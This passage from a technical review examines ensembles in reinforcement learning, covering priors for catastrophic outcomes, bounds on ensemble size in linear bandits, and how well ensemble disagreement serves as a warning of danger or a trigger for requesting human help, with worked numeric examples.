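An engineer can give a deep agent a prior that includes catastrophes. Lu and Van Roy suggest choosing a neural network's prior variance so that probable models span "plausible outcomes", and a disaster is a plausible outcome in many real settings. Osband and colleagues write that their prior functions could encode knowledge about the task, but they leave that to future work and list the right kind of prior function as an open question. Vashishtha also leaves structured priors to future work.

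The simplest version, a wider Gaussian, fails for the reason given in the first table. A skewed prior can describe the world better. For example, an agent that believes an unopened door is worth 1 with probability 95% and −100 with probability 5% does represent the catastrophe. But if that agent uses posterior sampling, it behaves like the agent in the two-door example and opens the door with probability 1 − q, where q is the probability it assigns to the door being deadly. To reduce this to 1% of episodes, the engineer would have to make the agent 99% sure that the door is deadly. If the true risk is 5%, the 99% prior is badly wrong, and the agent would also avoid nearly everything else it had not tried.

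DP-DQN might behave differently, because it trains one network on a weighted mixture of outcomes and so learns something closer to an average. If 5% of its invented rewards were −100 and the rest lay between 0 and 1, the average invented reward would be about −4.5. An average of −1 already trapped the agent on RiverSwim in most runs. But the stick-breaking weights are very uneven. With α = 3, the first ten of the 50 invented transitions carry 94% of the prior's weight on average. In 60% of episodes, none of those ten would have a reward of −100, and the agent might explore as much as before. Vashishtha did not test a prior of this kind.

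An engineer can avoid the counting problem more directly by adding a hand-written ensemble member that predicts the known disasters. This member covers only the dangers the engineer thought of, and under posterior sampling it still controls the agent only for its share of episodes. It becomes useful when the agent checks every proposed action against it.

### Small ensembles in linear bandits

A series of proofs shows that a modest number of ensemble members is enough in linear bandits. In a linear bandit, the agent chooses one action per round. Each action is a list of d numbers, and its average reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights.

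In Lu and Van Roy's original theorem, the number of ensemble members grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and in 2018 Osband and colleagues cited that analysis to support their agents. Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*, acknowledge a flaw in the proof and give a new bound, but that bound keeps regret low only if the ensemble grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds T. In 2023 Janz and colleagues proved that about d·log T members suffice, with regret of order d^2.5·√T up to logarithmic factors. Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling*, lowered the regret bound to d^1.5·√T, which matches the known bound for Thompson sampling. Hwang and Oh (2026), in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, then cut the number of members to about d·log d + d·log log T. Their agent redraws all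 its members' random perturbations whenever the data have changed enough, so an ensemble that missed a possibility gets another chance to include it.

These results are evidence that an ensemble can replace fresh posterior draws for keeping regret low, but the ensemble that theory guarantees to be sufficient may not be "small". The 2026 theorem of Janz and colleagues requires at least 2,000·d·log(T/δ) members, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For d = 10, a million rounds and δ = 1%, that is about 370,000. The constant is probably larger than necessary because of how the proof works. But they also prove a lower limit. With d/2 members or fewer, the agent has at least an even chance, on some problems, of losing an average of a quarter of a point per round forever.

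The lower limit of d/2 ensemble members comes from how the ensemble explores. Each member starts from a random list of d weights. When the available actions fill a ball, the chosen action points in the same direction as the member's weights, and the resulting data change the estimates only along directions the ensemble already covers. If the true weights point mostly in other directions, no member ever chooses actions that explore them. A hypothesis missing from the ensemble at the start therefore stays missing, even though the problem involves no danger and no neural network. If the last layer of a Q-network with 512 features is treated as a linear model, d/2 is 256, far above the 10 or 20 members in use. The limit describes a worst case, so it does not show that those agents must fail.

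The same 2026 proof is about regret, but it also has a reassuring implication for catastrophes. With high probability, at every round and for every direction in weight space, at least a tenth of the members deviate in that direction by at least the width of the region that the data still allow. Some of these directions make a given action look worse, so for any action, at least a tenth of the members value it at or below its true value. If the action is disastrous, those members predict a result at least that bad before the agent has tried it.

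This guarantee requires enough noise. The algorithm scales its noise using a known limit on the size of the true weights, which also limits the rewards, so someone must specify in advance how bad outcomes can be. If an engineer sets that limit from ordinary experience and leaves out the disaster, the guarantee no longer covers the disaster. The proof also does not extend to neural networks.

In this theory, an ensemble needs many more members when large losses are possible, even if its limit is right. In Lu and Van Roy's theorem, the extra regret per round, compared with Thompson sampling, is at most ε times the gap between the best and worst average rewards, and the required number of members grows roughly as 1/ε². With two actions, 1,000 rounds and a permitted extra loss of 0.1 per round, the formula gives about 13,000 members if the gap is 1 and about 240 million if the gap is 100. Because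 the proof is flawed, these numbers guarantee nothing, but they show how a fixed tolerance becomes harder to meet as the worst outcome gets worse. Phan and colleagues add that in an ordinary bandit, an ensemble whose size grows with log T is usually within a small fixed divergence of the posterior, but its regret can still grow in proportion to T.

All of this assumes that the agent can recover from a bad choice. In the setting Janz and colleagues study, every action has a mean reward between −1 and 1, so the worst mistake loses about 2 in expected reward, and the next round offers the same actions again. It is therefore enough for a tenth of the members to be right about an action, because when the others choose it, the result is added to every member's data and corrects the mistake. If a bad action is irreversible, the agent has to avoid it from the first round, and a randomly chosen member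 will do so only if it is one of the tenth that are right.

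## Disagreement as a warning of danger

The 2016 paper on bootstrapped DQN also proposed using ensembles for more than exploration. Osband and colleagues wrote that if all the members vote on each action, the split of the votes shows how uncertain the agent is about the best choice, so the agent "can know what it doesn't know". They thought this could be crucial where taking a poorly understood action is dangerous. Their evidence was a video of trained agents playing Atari games, in which the members agreed at clearly crucial moments and disagreed at less important ones.

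A vote among ensemble members is a weak warning of danger. Members can split their votes when two actions are about equally good, even if every member estimates both values accurately. They can also vote unanimously when their estimates of an action's value range from 1 to 100, as long as each member ranks that action first. In *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) make a similar objection to judging uncertainty by how strongly an agent favours its top action. They measure the spread of the members' outputs instead, as does most of the work below.

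### Turning the signal around

An exploring agent seeks out states where its ensemble members disagree, while a cautious agent avoids them. In the simplest case, the exploring agent adds a multiple of the spread to its average estimate, and the cautious agent subtracts it. A cautious agent can also use the lowest estimate among its ensemble members, or call for help when the spread passes a threshold.

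Suppose again that a familiar door is worth 0.5 and that the members' values for an unopened door have mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The last column adds a known reward of 30 for entering.

| Rule | Unopened door | Unopened door with a known 30 on entry |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one random member (posterior sampling) | Opens it in 48% of episodes | Opens it in 99.8% of episodes |
| Average plus one standard deviation | Opens it (10) | Opens it (40) |
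| Average minus one standard deviation | Stays out (−10) | Opens it (20) |
| Average minus three standard deviations | Stays out (−30) | Stays out (0) |
| Lowest of ten members | Stays out (about −15) | Opens it (about 15) |
| Call for help when the spread exceeds 5 | Calls | Calls |

The cautious rules keep the agent away from the first door even though almost no member predicts a loss of 100. Disagreement can therefore be useful even when the ensemble lacks the catastrophic hypothesis. But the rules also keep the agent away from every harmless door it has not tried. A large enough known gain outweighs any fixed penalty, and only the call for help does not depend on the gain.

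Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, reversed the sign within a single agent. Their simulated robot steers around a moving obstacle such as a pedestrian. Five networks, each run 20 times with different dropout masks, predict the probability that each of 11 possible headings ends in a collision. The robot takes the heading with the lowest cost:

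cost = w · (variance of the 100 predictions) + 25 · (their average) + 2 · (time to the goal)

The weight w rises steadily during training from −50,000 to 200. At the start, a standard deviation of 0.05 among the predictions lowers the cost by 125, while a certain collision raises it by only 25, so the robot seeks out situations where the predictions disagree most. This is acceptable in a simulator, where crashes do no harm. At the end, the robot avoids disagreement so strongly that it would prefer a certain collision to the extreme case where half the predictions are 0 and half are 1. The cost in that case is 62.5 plus the travel time, compared with 25 plus the travel time when all the predictions agree on a crash.

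The robot predicts collisions rather than total reward because disagreement about a Q-function combines uncertainty about different outcomes, such as whether the robot will reach its goal and whether it will crash. This approach comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017), which used 50 bootstrapped networks in simulation but only five in real-world tests, where the computation had to run in real time. In that system, the penalty for uncertainty grows with speed, so an uncertain robot slows down. Lütjens and colleagues removed this link because slowing down or stopping is not always safe, for example on a highway.

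Lütjens and colleagues tested the warning on inputs that training had not included. In a small example, they trained the network only on obstacles to the robot's right. When obstacles appeared on the left, the network wrongly predicted that some colliding headings were safe. But its predictions for headings towards the obstacle also varied widely, so the robot could choose a heading that was consistently predicted to be safe. In a larger simulation, they added noise to the robot's readings of the obstacle, dropped a fifth of the readings at random, or hid the obstacle's position or speed. They report fewer collisions than for a robot that did not use its uncertainty estimates.

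### Lava in new levels

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested whether agents avoid a known danger in new environments. Their first environments were 5 by 5 grids with one goal cell (reward 1) and one lava cell (reward −1). Each agent trained on a limited number of grids, then had one attempt at each new grid without further learning. Even after training on 1,000 grids, a plain DQN walked into lava on some of the new ones, although it could have failed harmlessly by running out of time.

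Averaging the Q-values of nine independently trained DQNs significantly reduced these deaths. In one state shown by Kenton and colleagues, one of the nine networks preferred to step into the lava, but the average of all nine did not. A posterior sampler that had drawn that network would have stepped into the lava. A separate classifier that blocked actions it classified as catastrophic also reduced deaths, but with more than 100 training grids it solved fewer new grids than the plain DQN, possibly because it was too cautious. The averaged agent did not use the size of the disagreement. It did better because the networks' mistakes partly cancelled out, so the result supports averaging but is only indirect evidence that disagreement signals danger.

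Averaging gave little benefit in CoinRun, a harder platform game in which the agent runs and jumps to a coin. Kenton and colleagues simplified the game so that lava was the only obstacle, then trained five agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels using proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns a policy directly along with an estimate of each state's value. Neither a majority vote nor an average of the five policies significantly reduced deaths on new levels, apart from a slight improvement with 10 training levels. Dropout agents did worse than the baseline. Kenton and colleagues suspect that timing explains the difference from the grid, where death follows one step after the bad move. In CoinRun, an agent jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, and it cannot change course in the air.

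They then used disagreement directly, as a signal for calling a human. The score was

U = α · (average value) + β · (standard deviation of the values)

where the values are the five agents' estimates for the current state. If U crosses a threshold, the agent calls for help. They ran the averaged agent once through each of 1,000 new levels and compared scores with and without the standard deviation. With 10 training levels, including it gave better predictions of a death in the next step. It helped less when the task was to predict a death within ten steps, and less again for agents trained on more levels.

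The alarm therefore worked best one step before the lava, when the agent was already in the air and a human could no longer intervene. The fear model similarly gave a warning only when the pole was already falling. Two features of the design may have weakened the earlier warnings. The agents estimated the value of states, not of actions, so the score could not flag a jump before the agent made it. Running out of time also carried the same reward of −5 as falling into lava, so the values distinguished the two only through the discount for delay.

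### Rehearsing accidents in a simulator

A penalty on spread responds to any kind of doubt. *Cautious Adaptation in RL*, or CARL, asks instead how many members predict a disaster. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, first train an ensemble in varied simulated environments where accidents do no lasting harm. Each member learns how the world moves and which states are catastrophic. In the new environment the agent plans as follows:

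1. It proposes many sequences of actions and uses the ensemble to predict where each one leads.
2. At every predicted step, it counts the share of members that put the probability of catastrophe above a threshold.
3. It adds these shares along the sequence, multiplies the sum by a caution weight and subtracts the result from the predicted reward.
4. It takes the first action of the best sequence, records what happens and plans again.

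If two in five members predict a crash at each of three steps, the sum is 1.2. If no member predicts one, the sum is zero, however much the members disagree about everything else. CARL therefore needs some members that predict catastrophes, and it gets them by letting the agent have accidents beforehand.

A second version of CARL has no catastrophe predictor and scores each plan by the average of the worst half of its predicted rewards. In the two-door example, the worst half of the possible rewards for the unopened door averages −9.1, so the agent stays out.

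Zhang and colleagues tested both versions outside the training range. Cars trained at widths between 0.05 and 0.1 had to turn a corner at widths up to 0.2. At the largest width, only the version with the catastrophe predictor completed the turn. It drove more slowly and swung wide, while the other agents hit the edge of the road in nearly every episode. A simulated running robot with a disabled front foot earned a reward of about 1,400 with the catastrophe predictor and nearly 1,200 when it adapted without any caution. It earned 750 when it judged plans only by their worst rewards, so this form of caution did not replace the catastrophe predictor.

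In the pole-balancing test, the agents trained on poles of length 0.4 to 0.8. At lengths of 1.5 and above, nearly every method failed in every episode, though CARL took longer to fail. Within the training range, the version with the catastrophe predictor earned slightly less reward than an incautious agent. The danger in all of these tests was familiar from training, since a wider car can hit the same road edge and a longer pole falls in the same way.

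### Cautious values from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try an action to correct an estimate that is too high. Many methods therefore lower their estimates where ensemble members disagree. The designer must decide how much disagreement counts as large, since a spread of 0.5 may be large in one task and trivial in another.

*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) scales the ensemble's disagreement using conformal prediction, which derives error bounds from held-out data. The method holds back a fifth of the dataset and measures how far the ensemble's average value estimates are from satisfying the Bellman equation on it. It then finds a number q that most of these errors, say 90%, do not exceed, and divides the disagreement in every state by q. If q is 2, a disagreement of 0.5 becomes 0.25 and a disagreement of 4 becomes 2. The agent learns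 more cautious values where the result is above 1 and more optimistic ones where it is below 1.

Conformal prediction guarantees that a new error from the same source will be at most q with at least the chosen probability. It guarantees nothing about the disagreement in a particular state or about states unlike those in the dataset. Upadhyay describes the division as a global rescaling.

The scale still had a large effect on learning. On one hopping task, the score fell from 59.3 to 16.1 without the division. It also fell from 59.4 to 16.8 when the ensemble had five members instead of three, because the larger ensemble disagreed more and the agent became too cautious. These figures come from a single training run each. Over nine simulated walking, running and hopping tasks, UNIQ averaged 85.2, against 81.6 for the method it extends and 92.9 for the best method, which needs a much larger ensemble.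 These scores measure ordinary performance, and Upadhyay did not count accidents or place the agent in deliberately unfamiliar states.

Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, question the common practice of taking the lowest estimate for each action separately. Suppose one ensemble member values two actions at 10 and 0, and another values them at 0 and 10. The lowest estimates are 0 and 0, which match neither member's estimates and give every policy a value of 0. Their method, ERSAC, keeps each member's list of values together and judges a policy by the worst list in a set. If the set consists of the two lists and all the mixtures between them, choosing each action half the time is worth 5 in the worst case, rather than 0.

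Chenreddy and Delage obtained better results with an oval-shaped set that covers only 90% of the members than with one that covers them all, probably because the smaller set leaves out extreme estimates. But near a danger, the extreme estimate may be the one that matters. Suppose 19 members estimate the value of a risky door at 31, and the other, which predicts a disaster, estimates it at −70. The full set has a worst case of −70, so an agent with a safe alternative worth 0.5 stays out. The 90% set runs from 20.9 to 31, so even its worst case is above 0.5 and the agent goes in.

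Chenreddy and Delage vary how much data the agent gets and how cautious the policy that collected it was. In one task, the agent decides when to replace a machine that is wearing out. An operator who always replaces it early leaves few records of what happens near a breakdown, so data can realistically be thin around a danger. With the smallest datasets, the gains were sometimes large. On a simulated moon landing with 1,000 transitions, the 90% set scored 97 and the lowest-estimate rule scored 69, but with 100,000 transitions the scores were 104 and 98. Agents were tested in the same environments where the data was collected, and Chenreddy and Delage report returns rather than the frequency of breakdowns or crashes. They also warn that their training objective can reduce the distribution to a single estimate unless something like a fixed prior prevents it. All the samples share one training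 target, which removed the disagreement in the earlier two-state example.

### Unfamiliar states and harmful ones

Recent work on robot arms tests more directly whether disagreement predicts failure. A vision–language–action policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) studied the disagreement between two such policies on ten simulated household tasks. Disagreement ranked the tasks well by failure rate, with an average correlation of 0.75. But counting the training demonstrations for each task gave 0.82, so disagreement may have reflected little more than how much training data each task had.

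Within a task, the alarm at first predicted failure from the starting position barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55 after some additional training. Keller and colleagues attribute much of this to the benchmark, in which starting positions differ little and the policy often succeeds from a given start on one attempt and fails on the next. When they changed the inputs in ways absent from the policy's training, such as blacking out a camera, rewording the instruction or moving an object, the AUROC for failure within a task rose to 0.75.

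Some unfamiliar inputs were much easier to detect than others. Disagreement between two policies perfectly separated inputs with a blacked-out wrist camera from normal starting positions (AUROC 1.00). The AUROC was 0.97 when the instruction named objects that were not in the scene, even though the instruction and the scene were each familiar. It was only 0.69 when the target was moved by 10 cm, and 0.62 when the robot's reading of its own hand position was off by 3 cm.

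How easily a change could be detected did not show how much it harmed performance. Keller and colleagues also developed a signal that needs less computation and no second policy. It compares the policy's internal features with those of its training demonstrations. The best version detected some changes almost perfectly, but some of these lowered the robot's success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others caused complete failure. Changes to the scene that it detected only moderately well lowered the success rate by about 40 points. An alarm with a single threshold would stop the robot for some harmless changes and miss some damaging ones.

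Bykovets and colleagues found that PPO agents face the same trade-off between diversity and performance that Lin and colleagues described for Q-functions. Their preferred compromise, Masksembles, gives one network a fixed set of partly overlapping dropout masks. Engineers can adjust the overlap to make the model more like one shared network or more like several separate ones. In their comparison on simulated robots and Atari games, Masksembles matched the reward of ordinary agents and still detected unfamiliar states well.

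### Mistakes that all members share

Disagreement cannot reveal an error that every member makes. Suppose a member's error in some state is a shared part c plus a part e of its own, where c has standard deviation S across situations and the e's are independent with standard deviation s. For K members,

average squared error of the ensemble's mean = S² + s²/K

average variance between members = s²

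The shared part does not appear in the second formula. If S is 10 and s is 1, the ensemble is typically wrong by about 10 but has a spread of only 1, and adding members does not help.

A disagreement alarm can still work if shared and individual errors grow in the same places. Suppose the shared error S and the spread s are 0.1 and 0.05 in familiar states, and 10 and 1 in unfamiliar ones. The spread understates the error by a factor of ten in unfamiliar states, but a threshold of 0.5 on the spread still separates the two groups. The alarm fails where only the shared error grows. If the networks respond to an icy road exactly as they do to a dry one, the spread on the icy road is still 0.05, but the shared error may be 100. The alarm would also not go off in Adventure Seeker if all the networks learned to walk off the hill.

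The tests so far say little about this case, as a comparison of what each one changed shows.

| Work | What was new at test time | What the test counted |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | New levels built by the same rules | Deaths in lava |
| Lütjens and colleagues | Obstacles on the untrained side; noisy or missing readings | Collisions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Wider cars, longer poles, larger balls, a different disabled joint | Crashes, falls and drops |
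| Upadhyay | Nothing by design | Task score |
| Chenreddy and Delage | Nothing at test time; scarce or one-sided training data | Task score |
| Keller and colleagues | Changed wording, images, scenes and robot readings | Failed tasks |

Several of these tests use inputs of a kind absent from training, so they are fair evidence that disagreement can detect unfamiliar appearances. None of them introduces a new kind of harm. In principle, this should matter less for a spread penalty than for CARL, because the spread does not depend on a definition of the harm. But the changes in the tests were mostly visible. Dangers that look ordinary remain the hard case, and the members are also most likely to share an error on them.

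### What a good ranking can and cannot do

The evidence for using ensemble disagreement as an alarm is stronger than for using it in posterior sampling, because an alarm only requires ranking states correctly, which ensembles often do. Keller and colleagues make the same point about handing control to a supervisor.

When danger is rare, even an alarm that ranks states well gives mostly false warnings. Suppose one state in 1,000 is dangerous, and the spreads in safe and dangerous states follow two bell curves of equal width. An alarm with an AUROC of 0.98, set to sound in 5% of safe states, catches 90% of the dangerous ones. Over a million states, it gives 900 correct warnings and 49,950 false ones, so about one alarm in 56 is real. With an AUROC of 0.80, the average for two-policy disagreement on the altered starting positions in Keller's study, the alarm catches about a third of the dangerous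 states, and about one alarm in 155 is real. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how rare the danger is.

Setting the threshold is a separate problem, since nobody knows in advance how much disagreement signals danger. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026), the agent asks for advice when its current disagreement exceeds a chosen percentile of recent values. Because this threshold depends only on how the current value ranks among recent ones, it adapts as disagreement shrinks during training. But the agent then asks for advice in a roughly constant share of states, regardless of how many are dangerous.

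Abouelazm and colleagues trained an agent to cross simulated intersections without traffic lights, with help from a rule-based driver that knows the exact position of every vehicle. The agent requests advice when the members of its ensemble disagree or when it expects widely varying outcomes. On three intersections it had not seen, it succeeded in 74% of attempts in fairly dense traffic, against 67% for an agent trained without advice, and in 61% against 55% in the densest traffic. Advice for a single step at a time gave no clear gain. Following the expert for five steps and then driving alone for at least five worked best. Allowing advice during 75% of training made the agent worse than having none. The study did not compare this trigger with the same amount of advice at random moments, so the gain may come mostly from the expert. Adding an emergency stop after training raised success to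 76%, but the stop is triggered by the expected variation in outcomes, not by disagreement.

An alarm's usefulness also depends on what happens after it sounds. In Keller's study, the supervisor was a second policy trained on altered inputs. With the wrist camera blacked out, the supervisor succeeded in 50% of attempts and the original policy in none, so handing over control clearly helped. But when something hid most of the target object from the main camera, the supervisor did 9 percentage points worse than the original policy.

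An agent that treats disagreement among its ensemble members as a warning cannot explore by posterior sampling in the usual way, because the actions it would need to try are the ones on which the members disagree. If disagreement is penalized, the agent avoids those actions, collects no data on them, and remains as uncertain as before. If the agent calls for help instead, the helper's actions supply the missing data and can end the uncertainty. Keller and colleagues tested this by letting a robot request 75 demonstrations over 15 rounds of training. Its final success rate was 54.7% when it made requests at random, 61.9% when it chose them by the disagreement between two policies, and 65.7% when it used their single-policy signal, which needs less computation.
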